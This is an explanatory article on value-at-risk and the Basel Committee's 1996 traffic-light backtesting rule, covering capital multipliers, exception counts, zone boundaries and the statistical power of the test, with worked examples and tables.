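# Value-at-Risk Backtesting and the Basel Traffic-Light Approach

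## What is value-at-risk, and why do regulators let banks calculate their own?

Value-at-risk (VaR) is a forecast of the loss that a portfolio should exceed on only a small share of days, such as 1%. Banks use it to monitor their trading desks, and since the late 1990s supervisors have let large banks use their own risk models to set part of their capital. Supervisors check those models by backtesting, or comparing past forecasts with what then happened. The standard rule for interpreting the results comes from the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and bank supervisors that agrees on standards for its member countries to adopt. The rule is called the "traffic-light approach" because it sorts banks into green, yellow and red zones by the number of days on which they lost more than their VaR.

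Suppose a bank ends Monday with a portfolio of shares and currencies whose one-day 99% VaR is $10 million. If the model is right, the bank has a 1% chance of losing more than $10 million on Tuesday. Over a year of about 250 trading days, it should expect to lose more than its VaR on two or three days.

The 10 million is the loss at which the worst 1% of days begins, and the bank can lose more. Losses of 11 million and 300 million both lie beyond VaR, which doesn't indicate which to expect. The Basel Committee's *Market risk terminology*, the glossary to its current rules, defines VaR as "a measure of the worst expected loss" at a given confidence level, which could be mistaken for a maximum. VaR also excludes the effect of trades the bank makes during Tuesday, because the calculation holds Monday evening's positions fixed.

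### From past market moves to one number

In statistical terms VaR is a quantile. Write *L* for tomorrow's loss, counting a gain as a negative loss. The 99% VaR is the smallest amount *x* that the loss has no more than a 1% chance of exceeding:

$$\mathrm{VaR}_{99\%} = \min\{x : P(L > x) \le 0.01\}$$

Nobody knows the true distribution of tomorrow's loss, so historical simulation estimates it from recent market moves. Suppose the bank holds shares worth 400 million and foreign currency worth 300 million. It takes the market moves from each of the last 250 trading days and applies them, one day at a time, to its current portfolio. On one of those days shares fell by 2% and the currency rose by 0.5%, so today's portfolio would have lost 8 million on the shares and gained 1.5 million on the currency, a net loss of 6.5 million. Repeating this for every day gives 250 results. Suppose the four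 largest losses are 16, 12, 10 and 9.5 million. Two of the 250 results (0.8%) are losses above 10 million, and three (1.2%) are losses above 9.5 million. The 99% VaR is therefore 10 million, the third largest loss.

Historical simulation needs no theory of how prices behave, which is much of its appeal. But the result depends on a handful of days, and so on which days fall inside the window. The Basel Committee's *An internal model-based approach to market risk capital requirements* (1995) noted that a short history can give a very low VaR if markets have been calm for a while, while a long one reacts slowly when conditions change. Banks can also use the variance-covariance method, which combines estimates of how much each price varies and how closely prices move together into a single spread of outcomes, or Monte Carlo simulation, which draws large numbers of random scenarios.

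Whichever method is used, VaR does not measure how large the losses beyond it are. If the 16 million loss in the list above were 60 million, VaR would still be 10 million. Expected shortfall is the average loss over a stated worst share of days, such as the worst 2.5%. The six worst days in the example are roughly that share, and the same change would raise their average loss from about 11 million to about 18 million.

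### Why a larger VaR costs a bank money

A bank's capital is, roughly, what its shareholders have put in plus the profits it has kept. If a bank owns assets worth 100 and owes 92 to depositors and other creditors, its capital is 8, and it can lose 8 before those creditors are at risk. Supervisors considered relying on limits to the size of trading positions instead of requiring capital. According to *The Supervisory Treatment of Banks' Market Risk* (1994), a Reserve Bank of Australia research paper, they rejected this mainly because a limit only caps the loss, and the bank still needs capital to absorb it.

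Under the rules in the Basel Committee's *Overview of the Amendment to the Capital Accord to incorporate market risks* (1996), a bank with an approved model had to hold capital equal to the higher of the previous day's VaR and three times the average VaR of the last sixty business days. This VaR covered ten trading days, because a bank may be unable to get out of losing positions overnight. Banks could calculate it by multiplying the one-day VaR by the square root of ten, about 3.16. A steady one-day VaR of 10 million therefore becomes 31.6 million over ten days, and the bank must hold about 95 million of capital.

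Every extra million of one-day VaR thus requires about 9.5 million more capital. Capital is costly because shareholders generally want a higher return than lenders do, and capital held against trading cannot also support loans. A model that produces a VaR of 8 million where another would produce 10 million frees about 19 million of capital without the bank selling any shares.

Many banks disliked the factor of three and argued that an accurate model should not need one. Hendricks and Hirtle (1997) answered this objection well in *Bank Capital Requirements for Market Risk*. If the capital requirement were simply a perfect ten-day 99% VaR, losses would exhaust it in 1% of ten-day periods, or roughly one period every four years. Supervisors could have asked for a far stricter quantile, such as 99.999%, but losses that rare leave almost no data for verifying a model, so the estimate would have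 been falsely precise. Multiplying by three is openly crude, but it leaves room for known faults in the models, such as understating extreme price moves, which happen more often than a normal distribution implies. A bank whose model does badly in the backtest can face a higher multiplier.

### The bargain of 1996

The first international capital standard, the Basel Accord of 1988, covered only credit risk, the risk that a borrower or trading partner fails to pay. In April 1993, the Basel Committee's *Supervisory Treatment of Market Risks* proposed adding a charge for losses from movements in market prices. For most positions, banks would calculate this charge with a fixed formula rather than their own value-at-risk models.

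For a diversified portfolio of easily traded shares, the formula took 4% of the gross position (everything the bank had bought plus everything it had sold short, meaning sold without owning) and 8% of the net position (the difference between the two). *The Supervisory Treatment of Banks' Market Risk*, a Reserve Bank of Australia paper, gives an example with 330 million of shares bought and 195 million sold short. The gross position is 525 million and the net position 135 million, so the charge is 21 million plus 10.8 million, or 31.8 million. The charge was easy to check but bore little relation to risk. When the Reserve Bank tried the formula on a small sample of actual share portfolios, about 30% of losses were larger than the charge. On several hundred randomly generated portfolios, it found no strong relationship between the charge and the losses. The paper concluded that the method of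 measurement was at fault and that raising the charge would be an inefficient way to fix it.

Banks made similar complaints that the formula gave them no reason to improve their risk management, gave too little credit for diversification, and would have forced them to measure the same risk twice, once for themselves and once for the regulator. They could also point to the proposal's own exception for currencies. With its supervisor's consent, a bank could use historical simulation, which meant revaluing its present holdings over five years of past exchange rates (about 1,300 observations) and taking the 65th largest two-week loss, plus a small add-on. According to *The Supervisory Treatment of Banks' Market Risk*, this method tracked losses better than the fixed formula did on Australian data.

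In the second half of 1994, the Basel Committee tested banks' models by asking fifteen large banks to calculate the ten-day 99% VaR of the same made-up portfolio of about 350 positions on the same date. The results varied widely, partly because some banks had interpreted the portfolio differently and their treatment of options (contracts whose value can change out of proportion to the underlying price) ranged from simple to sophisticated. After allowing for both, the Committee found that slightly over half of the results were reasonably close together, but a lot of variation remained. Part of the remaining variation came from the length of history the banks used, which ranged from a few months to several years. The choice between historical simulation and variance-covariance made no systematic difference.

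The Committee called this sufficiently reassuring to go ahead, which seems generous. The exercise compared the models' results on an invented portfolio, so it could show that the results differed but not which model was right. The Committee did learn from it which choices not to leave to the banks.

The Committee issued the final Amendment to the Accord in January 1996, for use by the end of 1997. It let banks choose their type of model but fixed much of the rest. Under the text published by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), a bank had to compute VaR daily at 99%, use at least a year of data and refresh the data at least every three months. It also needed its supervisor's explicit approval, a risk control unit independent of the traders, regular stress tests, and a model that its managers used in running the business. At a conference panel in Switzerland in 1996, Charles Freeland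 of the BIS said that banks could use their models, but "as a quid pro quo we insist on higher standards of control" (statement printed in Hellwig and Staub, 1996, *Capital Requirements for Market Risks Based on Inhouse Models*).

In the United States, Hendricks and Hirtle counted only seventeen commercial banks over the size threshold at the end of 1996, but those banks held nearly 98% of all trading positions at American commercial banks. Hendricks and Hirtle also saw an advantage in having banks use the same settings for VaR. In their annual reports for 1996, Bankers Trust gave an average daily VaR of 39 million dollars and J.P. Morgan gave one of 21 million, but the two figures were not directly comparable because Bankers Trust used a 99% confidence level and J.P. Morgan used 95%.

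### Checking a number that the bank supplies

The weakness of this bargain is that a bank calculates its own VaR and gains from a low one. Martin Hellwig, the economist who chaired the Swiss panel, noted that banks had until then built risk models for their own use. Once the models also determined required capital, banks might design them to keep that requirement small, or keep one model for themselves and another for the regulator. Regulators thought banks needed watching, yet were "entirely dependent on the risk measurements provided by the banks themselves". Hellwig doubted that the independent risk control unit solved this, because it reports to senior management, and if supervisors could trust those managers to listen to the unit, they would have no reason to impose a capital requirement.

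Robert Gumerlock of Swiss Bank Corporation replied that keeping two models would be illegal, because the rules tie the regulatory model to the one that the bank uses for trading and risk management. That deals with the second set of books. It does less about a single model tuned to give low answers, and the choice of data alone leaves room for tuning: one calm year satisfies the one-year minimum. Hellwig was not asking for a return to fixed formulas, however. Banks game those as well. The 1988 Accord gave mortgages half the risk weight of other loans, and there was evidence that banks had shifted towards mortgages although the difference in risk was smaller than that. (How far banks have in fact understated their VaR is an empirical matter, and a good deal of evidence has come in since 1996.)

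A supervisor can check a bank's VaR forecasts by comparing each one with the next day's actual result. A day on which the loss is larger than the VaR forecast counts as an exception. Coverage is the share of days on which the loss stays within VaR, and the regulatory target is 99%. The Basel Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996) gives the example of 200 trading days, over which an accurate model should on average cover 198 days and leave two exceptions. The check uses one-day VaR even though the capital rule uses ten-day VaR, partly because a year contains only about 25 separate ten-day periods.

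The French group BPCE had VaR exceptions on October 29, December 5 and December 29, 2025, and they raised its capital requirement, according to Risk.net's *BPCE VAR exceptions lift capital add-on*. Risk.net's *November VAR breach keeps Barclays in amber zone* reports that Barclays had five exceptions in the 250 trading days of 2025. That is coverage of 98% and twice as many exceptions as an accurate model produces on average, but it doesn't prove that the Barclays model was wrong.

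To see why, think of a courier firm that promises to deliver 99 parcels in 100 by noon. A customer watches the next 200 parcels and decides beforehand to drop the firm if five or more come late. Suppose the firm's promise is true. It will average two late parcels in 200, but by bad luck alone it will have five or more about 5% of the time, and the customer will then drop a firm that did nothing wrong. This is a false alarm, which statisticians call a type 1 error. Now suppose that the firm really delivers only 97 in 100 on time. It will average six late parcels, yet about 28% of the time it will have fewer than five and keep the contract. This is a miss, or type 2 error. The power of the test is the probability that it catches a firm that falls short by a stated amount. Against a 97% firm, it is about 72%. (These sums assume that one late parcel makes the next no more likely, which for parcels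 in a snowstorm, or for trading losses in a crisis, may well be false.)

The customer could instead drop the firm at three late parcels. This stricter rule lowers the chance of missing the 97% firm to about 6%, but raises the chance of a false alarm to nearly a third. To reduce both errors at once with a simple count, the customer has to watch more parcels.

Supervisors knew that counting exceptions can fail to identify a bad model. Werner Hermann of the Swiss National Bank told the panel that the method is easy and assumes little, but that "the catch is its poor power". When the Basel Committee adopted it, the Committee acknowledged that no setting of the test would catch all the bad models without also raising false alarms about many good ones. It still preferred a clear rule with known flaws to leaving everything to the judgement of individual supervisors.

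## How does the traffic-light test turn trading losses into a capital charge?

Under the rule that the Basel Committee published in January 1996, a bank with an approved model calculates its one-day 99% VaR every evening. The next evening it compares this figure with the day's trading result and records an exception if the loss was larger. Once a quarter it counts the exceptions of the past twelve months, or about 250 trading days. The count places the bank in the green, yellow or red zone, which guides the choice of multiplier in the capital formula. The Basel Committee's *Application guidance*, a chapter of the rulebook in force from December 2019, repeated this procedure almost word for word.

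The test's twelve-month window was a compromise between using more days, which makes the test more informative, and giving supervisors results at regular intervals. An exception therefore stays in the count for a year and affects four quarterly reviews. Under the American rules, the multiplier from one review applies until the next (Federal Reserve, *VaR-based measure*, 2014), so a bank may still hold extra capital for a February exception in March of the following year.

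Like VaR itself, the count of exceptions ignores how far a loss goes beyond VaR. Some people who commented on the American regulators' draft objected to this, according to the Federal Register's *Risk-Based Capital Standards* (1996). The Basel Committee preferred a plain count because it needs few statistical assumptions. The main one is that an exception today doesn't change the chance of an exception tomorrow. Supervisors can still consider the size of the losses when they decide how to respond.

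### Which result to compare with the forecast

The traffic-light test uses one-day VaR, although the capital requirement uses ten-day VaR. The Basel Committee decided against testing ten-day VaR because a large trading bank changes much of its portfolio within ten days, so the loss would come partly from positions that the forecast never covered. The other reason, as Hendricks and Hirtle explained, is that separate ten-day periods are scarce, so a supervisor would need nearly ten years to collect as many results as the one-day test provides in one year.

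A drawback of the test is that it checks one-day VaR, while the capital charge depends on ten-day VaR. For roughly normal results, multiplying one-day VaR by the square root of ten gives the correct ten-day figure if each day's price changes are equally variable and independent of the day before. If losses tend to follow losses, the ten-day figure will be too low even at a bank whose one-day figure passes every test. At American banks, the VaR being tested could also differ from the one in the capital formula, because rules published in the Federal Register required them to backtest the VaR they calculated for their own risk management.

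Positions also change during the day, and banks earn income that has nothing to do with market moves. Suppose VaR on Monday evening is 10 million. On Tuesday prices fall, and Monday's positions would have lost 12 million if the traders had left them alone. But the traders sell half of them early, and the bank loses only 7 million. The hypothetical result is an exception, but the actual result is not. On Wednesday, with VaR still at 10 million, the previous evening's positions would have lost 3 million, but a trader makes a bad bet at noon and the bank loses 13 million. This time only the actual result is an exception, and Tuesday evening's forecast could not have accounted for the bet because it had not been placed yet.

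Fees distort the comparison in the other direction. If a trading desk earns a steady 1 million a day in fees, its net loss exceeds 10 million only when it loses more than 11 million on its positions. A model that gives a VaR of 10 million when the right figure is 11 million will seem accurate. The Basel Committee noted that a bank could correct for this crudely by subtracting the average daily result from every day's result before counting the losses that exceed VaR, or more laboriously by breaking down each day's income by source.

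The hypothetical result is better for checking whether a bank calculates VaR correctly, because it is based on exactly the positions used in the forecast. But a bank that calculates VaR perfectly may still take large risks between one evening and the next, and only the actual result includes the gains and losses from these. The Basel Committee urged banks to develop both tests and let national supervisors choose which to emphasise. Its *Market Risk Amendment* (2005) confirmed that supervisors could require either or both, and specified that actual results should exclude fees, commissions and net interest income.

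In 1996 the American regulators chose to backtest against actual results, including fees and commissions. Almost all the respondents who addressed the question had asked for actual results, partly because a system to compute hypothetical ones would be expensive. Hendricks and Hirtle defended the choice by arguing that fees hide exceptions while intraday trading adds them, so the overall bias has no clear direction. This defence is weak for any particular bank, because there is no reason for the two effects to cancel out. A bank with high fees and little intraday trading gets an easier test. By 2014 the Federal Reserve had banks exclude fees, commissions, reserves, net interest income and intraday trading. The current Basel rules require tests against both actual and hypothetical results and use the higher count of exceptions, according to the Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal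 models approach*.

### The capital formula and the zones

Write *C* for the capital a bank must hold against general market risk today, VaR for its ten-day 99% value-at-risk, and *m* for the multiplier. The 1996 requirement is then:

$$C = \max\left\{\mathrm{VaR}_{\text{yesterday}},\ \ m \times \frac{1}{60}\sum_{i=1}^{60}\mathrm{VaR}_{i\text{ days ago}}\right\}$$

The multiplier, *m*, applies only to the sixty-day average. According to *Assessing Financial Model Risk* (2013), the multiplied average is normally larger than yesterday's VaR because *m* is at least three. Yesterday's VaR is larger only if it is more than three times the recent average, which would require the bank's risk to jump very suddenly. A supervisor who thinks poorly of a bank's risk management can set the starting multiplier above three. The backtest then adds a "plus" of between 0 and 1 to the starting multiplier.

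| Exceptions in 250 days | Zone | Plus | Multiplier | Chance that an accurate model has this many or fewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Green | 0 | 3.00 | 8.11% |
| 1 | Green | 0 | 3.00 | 28.58% |
| 2 | Green | 0 | 3.00 | 54.32% |
| 3 | Green | 0 | 3.00 | 75.81% |
| 4 | Green | 0 | 3.00 | 89.22% |
| 5 | Yellow | 0.40 | 3.40 | 95.88% |
| 6 | Yellow | 0.50 | 3.50 | 98.63% |
| 7 | Yellow | 0.65 | 3.65 | 99.60% |
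| 8 | Yellow | 0.75 | 3.75 | 99.89% |
| 9 | Yellow | 0.85 | 3.85 | 99.97% |
| 10 or more | Red | 1.00 | 4.00 | 99.99% (for exactly 10) |

(The current Basel text has the same boundaries but calls the yellow zone amber and uses lower multipliers, from 1.5 to 2.)

The last column comes from the binomial distribution, which gives the chance of each possible count when every day carries the same independent chance of an exception. For an accurate model that chance is 1%. The probability of no exceptions at all is 0.99 multiplied by itself 250 times, or 8.1%. A single exception could fall on any of 250 days, so its probability is 250 × 0.01 × 0.99²⁴⁹, or 20.5%. In general, the chance of *k* or fewer exceptions is:

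$$P(X \le k) = \sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom{250}{j}\,0.01^{\,j}\,0.99^{\,250-j}$$

The Basel Committee set the zones using the probability that an accurate 99% VaR model produces a given number of exceptions or fewer in 250 trading days. The yellow zone begins at five exceptions, the first count for which this probability reaches 95%. The probability is 89.22% for four exceptions and 95.88% for five. The red zone begins at ten exceptions, where the probability reaches 99.99%, a threshold that nine exceptions narrowly miss.

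An accurate model has about a 10.8% chance (100% minus 89.22%) of leaving the green zone, not 5%. This is because the 95% includes the chance of exactly five exceptions, which already puts a bank in the yellow zone. The chance that an accurate model lands in the red zone is about one in 4,000.

The same rule works for any number of days. Over 500 days, yellow would begin at nine exceptions and red at fifteen. These are less than double the one-year boundaries because luck matters proportionally less in a longer record.

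The Committee used three zones because no single cut-off kept the risks of rejecting an accurate model and accepting an inaccurate one both low. In the green zone, the result is consistent with an accurate model. In the red zone, the model is almost certainly inaccurate. In the yellow zone between them, the count alone does not show whether the model is accurate, so the supervisor needs more information.

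### Where the increments come from

An error of one or two percentage points in coverage can mean a large error in VaR. If daily results follow a normal distribution, the loss that a bank exceeds on 1% of days is 2.33 standard deviations, and the loss it exceeds on 3% of days is 1.88. A model with 97% coverage therefore produces a VaR about a fifth too low, and the bank's capital is too low by the same proportion.

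The Basel Committee chose increments that would roughly correct for this. Five exceptions in 250 days are 2% of days, which implies coverage of 98%. If results are normally distributed, 98% coverage corresponds to 2.05 standard deviations, but the bank should have reported 2.33. The ratio of the two, before rounding, is 1.133. To bring capital back to the level an accurate model would have produced, the multiplier has to rise from 3 to 3 × 1.133, or 3.40, which is a plus of 0.40.

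The Committee published this calculation only for five exceptions, but it nearly reproduces the rest of the table as well. Write *z* for the normal quantile at a given coverage. For *k* exceptions, the plus should be:

$$\text{plus}(k) = 3\left(\frac{z_{0.99}}{z_{1-k/250}} - 1\right)$$

| Exceptions | Implied coverage | Normal quantile | Calculated plus | Plus in the 1996 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
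| 5 | 98.0% | 2.054 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 6 | 97.6% | 1.977 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| 7 | 97.2% | 1.911 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 8 | 96.8% | 1.852 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| 9 | 96.4% | 1.799 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 96.0% | 1.751 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The two columns never differ by more than 0.03. This is a little awkward for the Committee, which wrote that concern about "fat tails" (extreme results being more common than under a normal distribution) was an important factor in its choice of increments. With fat tails, the 99% and 98% quantiles lie further apart, so the correction should be larger. Take Student's *t* distribution with four degrees of freedom, a bell curve with much heavier tails than the normal one. Its 99% quantile is about 1.25 times its 98% quantile, and five exceptions would then call for a plus of 0.75 instead of 0.40. If the Committee did make an allowance for fat tails in the increments, it is hard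 to find. (The basic factor of three does contain one.)

The calculation also assumes that the observed count reveals the model's true coverage. An accurate model that had five exceptions by chance needs no plus, while a poor model that would usually have more than five needs a plus above 0.40. The rule also departs from the formula below five exceptions. Four exceptions imply coverage of 98.4%, for which the formula gives a plus of about 0.25, but the rule adds nothing because an accurate model often has four. The plus therefore rises from zero to 0.40 at the fifth exception.

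The plus factor is capped at 1, however many exceptions there are. Twenty exceptions imply coverage of 92%, for which the formula would give a multiplier of almost 5. The bank's multiplier is still only 4, so the extra capital doesn't fully make up for the model's shortcomings, and the supervisor has to get the model repaired or withdraw approval.

### What the bank has to prove

In the green zone the supervisor normally does nothing. The Basel Committee did not want the increases in the yellow zone to be purely automatic, and wrote that it had "no interest in penalising banks solely for bad luck". But it said the supervisor should presume that the increase applies unless the bank can show that its model is fundamentally sound. This makes sense because the bank knows its positions and its code, and a supervisor could rarely prove a fault from outside.

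To make its case, the bank can backtest parts of its portfolio separately to see whether the exceptions come from a single desk or type of product. It can also test its forecasts at other confidence levels, where there are more exceptions to study. It should also explain every exception in writing. The Committee sorted the possible explanations into four groups.

The most serious causes of exceptions are faults in the basic integrity of the model. The bank's systems may miss some of its risk, for example because an overseas office reports its positions incorrectly, or they may contain an arithmetical error. Dividing by 250 instead of 225 in a variance calculation, for example, makes the variance 10% too low and VaR about 5% too low. The supervisor should apply the plus factor for exceptions with causes like these, and should consider withdrawing the model if the problem is severe. However,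 the backtest does not reliably find such errors. If trading results are normally distributed, a VaR that is 5% too low raises the average number of exceptions only from 2.5 a year to about 3.4, which is still in the green zone.

The next category is models that work as intended but are not precise enough. A model may divide bonds into too few groups by maturity, or leave out the difference between two interest rates that usually move together. All models approximate, so the Committee expected most banks to have some exceptions of this kind. It intended the plus factor for banks that had more trouble with them than others did.

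The third group covers bad luck and market moves that the model did not predict. Prices may move more than they did in the period used to estimate the model, or they may no longer move together as they did then. The Committee thought extra capital was generally the right response to a fault that a bank could correct, and contrasted such faults with an unexpected bout of volatility that nearly all models would fail to predict.

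The last group consists of losses from intraday trading or another event after the bank calculated its VaR. These losses do not necessarily count against the model, but the Committee told supervisors to consider applying the plus factor. A bank that computes both actual and hypothetical results can identify these cases easily, because they are exceptions only in the actual results.

This scheme does not clearly separate an imprecise model from an unlucky one. Suppose a bank estimates VaR from five years of prices, and volatility doubles. Its forecasts will lag for months, and it will have many exceptions. The bank can say that markets moved more than anyone expected. A supervisor could reply that the bank chose a five-year history when a shorter one would have caught up sooner. Both descriptions are true, and the Committee's categories do not determine which should decide the plus factor.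 Because the bank gains from the lenient reading and writes the explanations itself, the burden of proof matters only if supervisors are willing to reject explanations that sound reasonable.

### Ten exceptions or more

The red zone leaves little room for dispute. The supervisor should automatically raise the multiplier from three to four, investigate why the model missed so often, and require the bank to start improving it immediately.

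The Basel Committee allowed for one way a good model could end up in the red zone. The probabilities in the table assume that exceptions are independent. In a major "regime shift", volatilities and correlations change abruptly across markets, and a model estimated from past data will lag. It may then produce a string of exceptions within a few weeks, all with the same cause. These are weaker evidence against the model than ten independent exceptions. The supervisor might require the bank to incorporate the new conditions into its model as quickly as it can while keeping to its normal updating procedures. The Committee restricted this allowance to "the most extraordinary circumstances" and otherwise held to the automatic increase.

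The American regulators gave themselves more discretion. Under the Federal Register text, a supervisor could exclude exceptions for a bank in any zone if they were caused by sudden abnormal changes in interest or exchange rates, major political events or natural disasters. The regulators promised "significant flexibility and examiner judgment" in applying the test. Two respondents had wanted to go further and treat any event that hit many institutions as a regime shift. That would have excused banks' exceptions in every market-wide crisis, when simultaneous losses at many banks do the most damage.

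### Seven exceptions at one bank

The example bank again has a steady one-day VaR of 10 million dollars, so it must hold 94.9 million dollars of capital at a multiplier of three. It had no exceptions last year. This year it has one in February and two each in May, August and November, and next year it has none. If the supervisor applies the standard increments, the quarterly reviews go as follows.

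| Review at the end of | Exceptions in the last 250 days | Multiplier | Capital (millions of dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | 1 | 3.00 | 94.9 |
| June | 3 | 3.00 | 94.9 |
| September | 5 | 3.40 | 107.5 |
| December | 7 | 3.65 | 115.4 |
| March, next year | 6 | 3.50 | 110.7 |
| June, next year | 4 | 3.00 | 94.9 |

The first three exceptions do not raise the bank's capital requirement. The two exceptions in August move the bank into the yellow zone and add 12.6 million to the requirement. The November exceptions bring the total increase to 20.6 million. The requirement falls only as old exceptions drop out of the twelve-month window.

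The Basel Committee had banks combine market risk and credit risk in one capital ratio by multiplying the market risk charge by 12.5 (dividing it by the 8% minimum ratio) and adding the result to their risk-weighted assets. Seven exceptions therefore lower this bank's ratio as much as an extra 257 million of ordinary corporate loans would.

The example keeps VaR at 10 million, but at many banks it would have risen. With historical simulation over 250 days and an unchanged portfolio, three losses above 10 million are enough to push VaR above 10 million once the bank updates its data. Suppose the sixty-day average of one-day VaR has reached 12 million by the end of December. The requirement is then 138.5 million, about 44 million more than at the start. Of that increase, 19 million comes from the higher VaR and 25 million from the higher multiplier. The same losses raise both, although the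 higher VaR also makes further exceptions less likely.

The amount of capital the bank must hold also depends on its supervisor. Suppose VaR stayed at 10 million, and the two exceptions in November appear only in the actual results, because traders took on new positions on those days. A supervisor who tests hypothetical results counts five exceptions and requires 107.5 million in December, while one who tests actual results counts seven and requires 115.4 million. If the bank can prove that its model is sound and all seven exceptions were bad luck, the requirement can stay at 94.9 million. If the cause was an overseas office that misreported its positions, the bank should expect to hold the full 115.4 million, and it may lose permission to use the model.

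## How much can 250 trading days reveal about a model?

The zone boundaries come from probabilities for a bank whose model is right. How often the test catches a bank whose model is wrong depends on how wrong it is. Write *q* for the true chance of an exception on any one day, which is 1% for a model with 99% coverage and 3% for a model with 97% coverage. If the days are independent, the chance of exactly *k* exceptions in 250 days is:

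$$P(X = k) = \binom{250}{k}\, q^{\,k}\,(1-q)^{250-k}$$

There are about 7.8 billion ways to choose which five of 250 days are exceptions. For an accurate 99% model, each has a probability of 0.01⁵ × 0.99²⁴⁵, so the probability of exactly five exceptions is 6.7%. For a model that covers losses on only 97% of days, the same calculation with 0.03 and 0.97 gives 10.9%. Five exceptions are therefore only about 1.6 times as likely under the 97% model as under the accurate one.

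Over 250 trading days, chance can change the number of exceptions about as much as a flaw in the model does. An accurate 99% VaR model averages 2.5 exceptions a year, with a standard deviation of 1.6, while a model with only 98% coverage averages 5, with a standard deviation of 2.2. As a result, the two models often produce similar yearly counts.

### Why no single cut-off works

The Basel Committee published these probabilities alongside its 1996 rule, and the current Basel text reprints them. Each row below gives the error rates if a supervisor rejects every model with at least that row's number of exceptions in 250 days. The second column shows the rate of false alarms, and the remaining columns show the rates of misses.

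| Reject at | Accurate models rejected | 98% models accepted | 97% models accepted | 96% models accepted | 95% models accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 45.7% | 12.2% | 1.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| 4 | 24.2% | 26.2% | 5.7% | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 10.8% | 43.9% | 12.8% | 2.7% | 0.5% |
| 6 | 4.1% | 61.6% | 23.7% | 6.3% | 1.3% |
| 7 | 1.4% | 76.4% | 37.5% | 12.5% | 3.1% |
| 8 | 0.4% | 86.9% | 52.4% | 21.5% | 6.5% |
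| 10 | 0.03% | 97.0% | 77.9% | 45.5% | 19.5% |

Rejecting models with five or more exceptions rejects 10.8% of accurate models, but accepts 43.9% of models with 98% coverage and 12.8% of those with 97%. Lowering the cut-off to three reduces the share of 98% models accepted to about one in eight, but nearly half of the accurate models are then rejected. Raising it to seven leaves hardly any false alarms, but three quarters of the 98% models and more than a third of the 97% models are accepted.

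The Committee therefore used two cut-offs, five and ten, and left the space between them to judgement. The same probabilities, sorted by zone, show how much ends up there:

| True coverage | Green | Yellow | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 89.2% | 10.8% | 0.03% |
| 98% | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 97% | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
| 96% | 2.7% | 42.8% | 54.5% |
| 95% | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% |

Accurate models rarely land in the red zone, but a model that produces exceptions at three times the intended rate has only a 22% chance of landing there in a given year. It has about a two-in-three chance of landing in the yellow zone, where the bank can argue against a penalty. The red zone's automatic penalty becomes more likely than not only when coverage falls to about 96%.

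The Basel Committee wrote that accepting green results leads to "only a small chance of erroneously accepting an inaccurate model". This is true of models with 96% coverage or less, and arguable at 97%. It is wrong at 98%, where the chance is 43.9% by the Committee's own figures.

### What one or two percentage points are worth

Failing to detect a model with 98% coverage instead of the required 99% can leave a bank with too little capital. If trading results follow a normal distribution, VaR is about 12% too low at 98% coverage and about a fifth too low at 97%. The shortfall grows with fatter tails. Campbell (2005) repeated the 97% calculation for Student's *t* distribution with five degrees of freedom in *A Review of Backtesting and Backtesting Procedures* and found capital more than a quarter too small.

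The bank in the earlier example has a correct one-day VaR of $10 million and a capital requirement of $94.9 million. With a 97% model, it would report a VaR of $8.1 million and hold $76.7 million at the basic multiplier, saving $18 million. With a 98% model, it would save $11 million, and the backtest would place the model in the green zone in 44% of years.

### What a green result should do to a supervisor's belief

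A green result is evidence in the model's favour, but how much depends on what the supervisor believed beforehand. Suppose that four models in five are accurate and that the fifth has 98% coverage. (Nobody knows the real proportions. These are for illustration.) Bayes' rule weighs each possibility by how often it produces the result that the supervisor saw:

$$P(\text{98\% model} \mid \text{green}) = \frac{0.2 \times 0.439}{0.2 \times 0.439 + 0.8 \times 0.892} \approx 0.11$$

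After a green year, the chance that the model is faulty falls from 20% to 11%. This is useful evidence, but it is far from proof that the model is sound. If the faulty models have 97% coverage instead, a green result lowers the chance to 3.5%, because such models seldom stay green. A green result is therefore much better evidence against large faults than against moderate ones. Under the first set of assumptions, a yellow result raises the chance of a fault from 20% to 55%.

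The exact count contains more information than the zone. If a model is either accurate or a 98% model, each exception doubles the odds that it is the 98% one (0.02 divided by 0.01), and each day without an exception lowers them by about 1% (0.98 divided by 0.99). A full year with no exceptions lowers the chance of a faulty model from 20% to about 2%. Four exceptions raise it slightly, from 20% to 25%, because a 98% model has exactly four exceptions in 17.7% of years and an accurate model in only 13.4%. Yet the rule treats a bank with no exceptions and a bank with four alike, since both are green. At five exceptions, the number Barclays had in 2025, the chance is about 40%. Between four and five exceptions, the multiplier changes much more than the evidence does.

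### Ten yearly tests, or one test of four years

A bank with an accurate model has an 89.22% chance of staying in the green zone in any one year and a 32% chance (0.8922¹⁰) of staying there in all of ten separate years. About 68% of such banks therefore leave the green zone at least once in a decade. The true share is somewhat higher because supervisors count exceptions every quarter. Five exceptions between July and the following June put a bank in the yellow zone even if neither calendar year contains more than four. In a country with twenty banks, all with accurate models, about two will have five or more exceptions in an average year.

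Over the same ten years, a 98% model would leave the green zone between five and six times on average, so a supervisor who kept the whole record could tell the two models apart fairly well. But the formal count includes only the most recent twelve months.

The Committee's rule for other sample sizes makes it possible to see what a longer count would achieve:

| Days counted | Yellow begins at | Accurate models flagged | 98% models missed | 97% models missed |
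|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 5 | 10.8% | 43.9% | 12.8% |
| 500 | 9 | 6.7% | 33.1% | 3.5% |
| 1,000 | 15 | 8.2% | 10.3% | under 0.1% |

With four years of data, the test misses the 98% model about 10% of the time, down from 44% with one year, and raises slightly fewer false alarms. An accurate model now averages 10 exceptions and the 98% model 20. The gap between these averages is four times as wide as with one year of data, while the spread due to luck has only doubled. False alarms do not fall steadily as the sample grows because the cut-off has to be a whole number.

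The drawback of a four-year count is that most of the data are old. In four years a bank changes its positions, its traders and usually its model, so the count partly tests a model that no longer exists. For example, a model might cover 99% of days for three years, then only 97% in the fourth because the bank starts trading a new kind of option that the model handles badly. The four-year count then averages 15, exactly the cut-off, and flags the bank only slightly more than half the time. The one-year count catches the same fault 87% of the time. A four-year count would also penalize a bank that has repaired its model, because exceptions from the old version would stay in the count for four years. The Committee could have chosen a different compromise, but not one that detects small faults and recent faults equally well.

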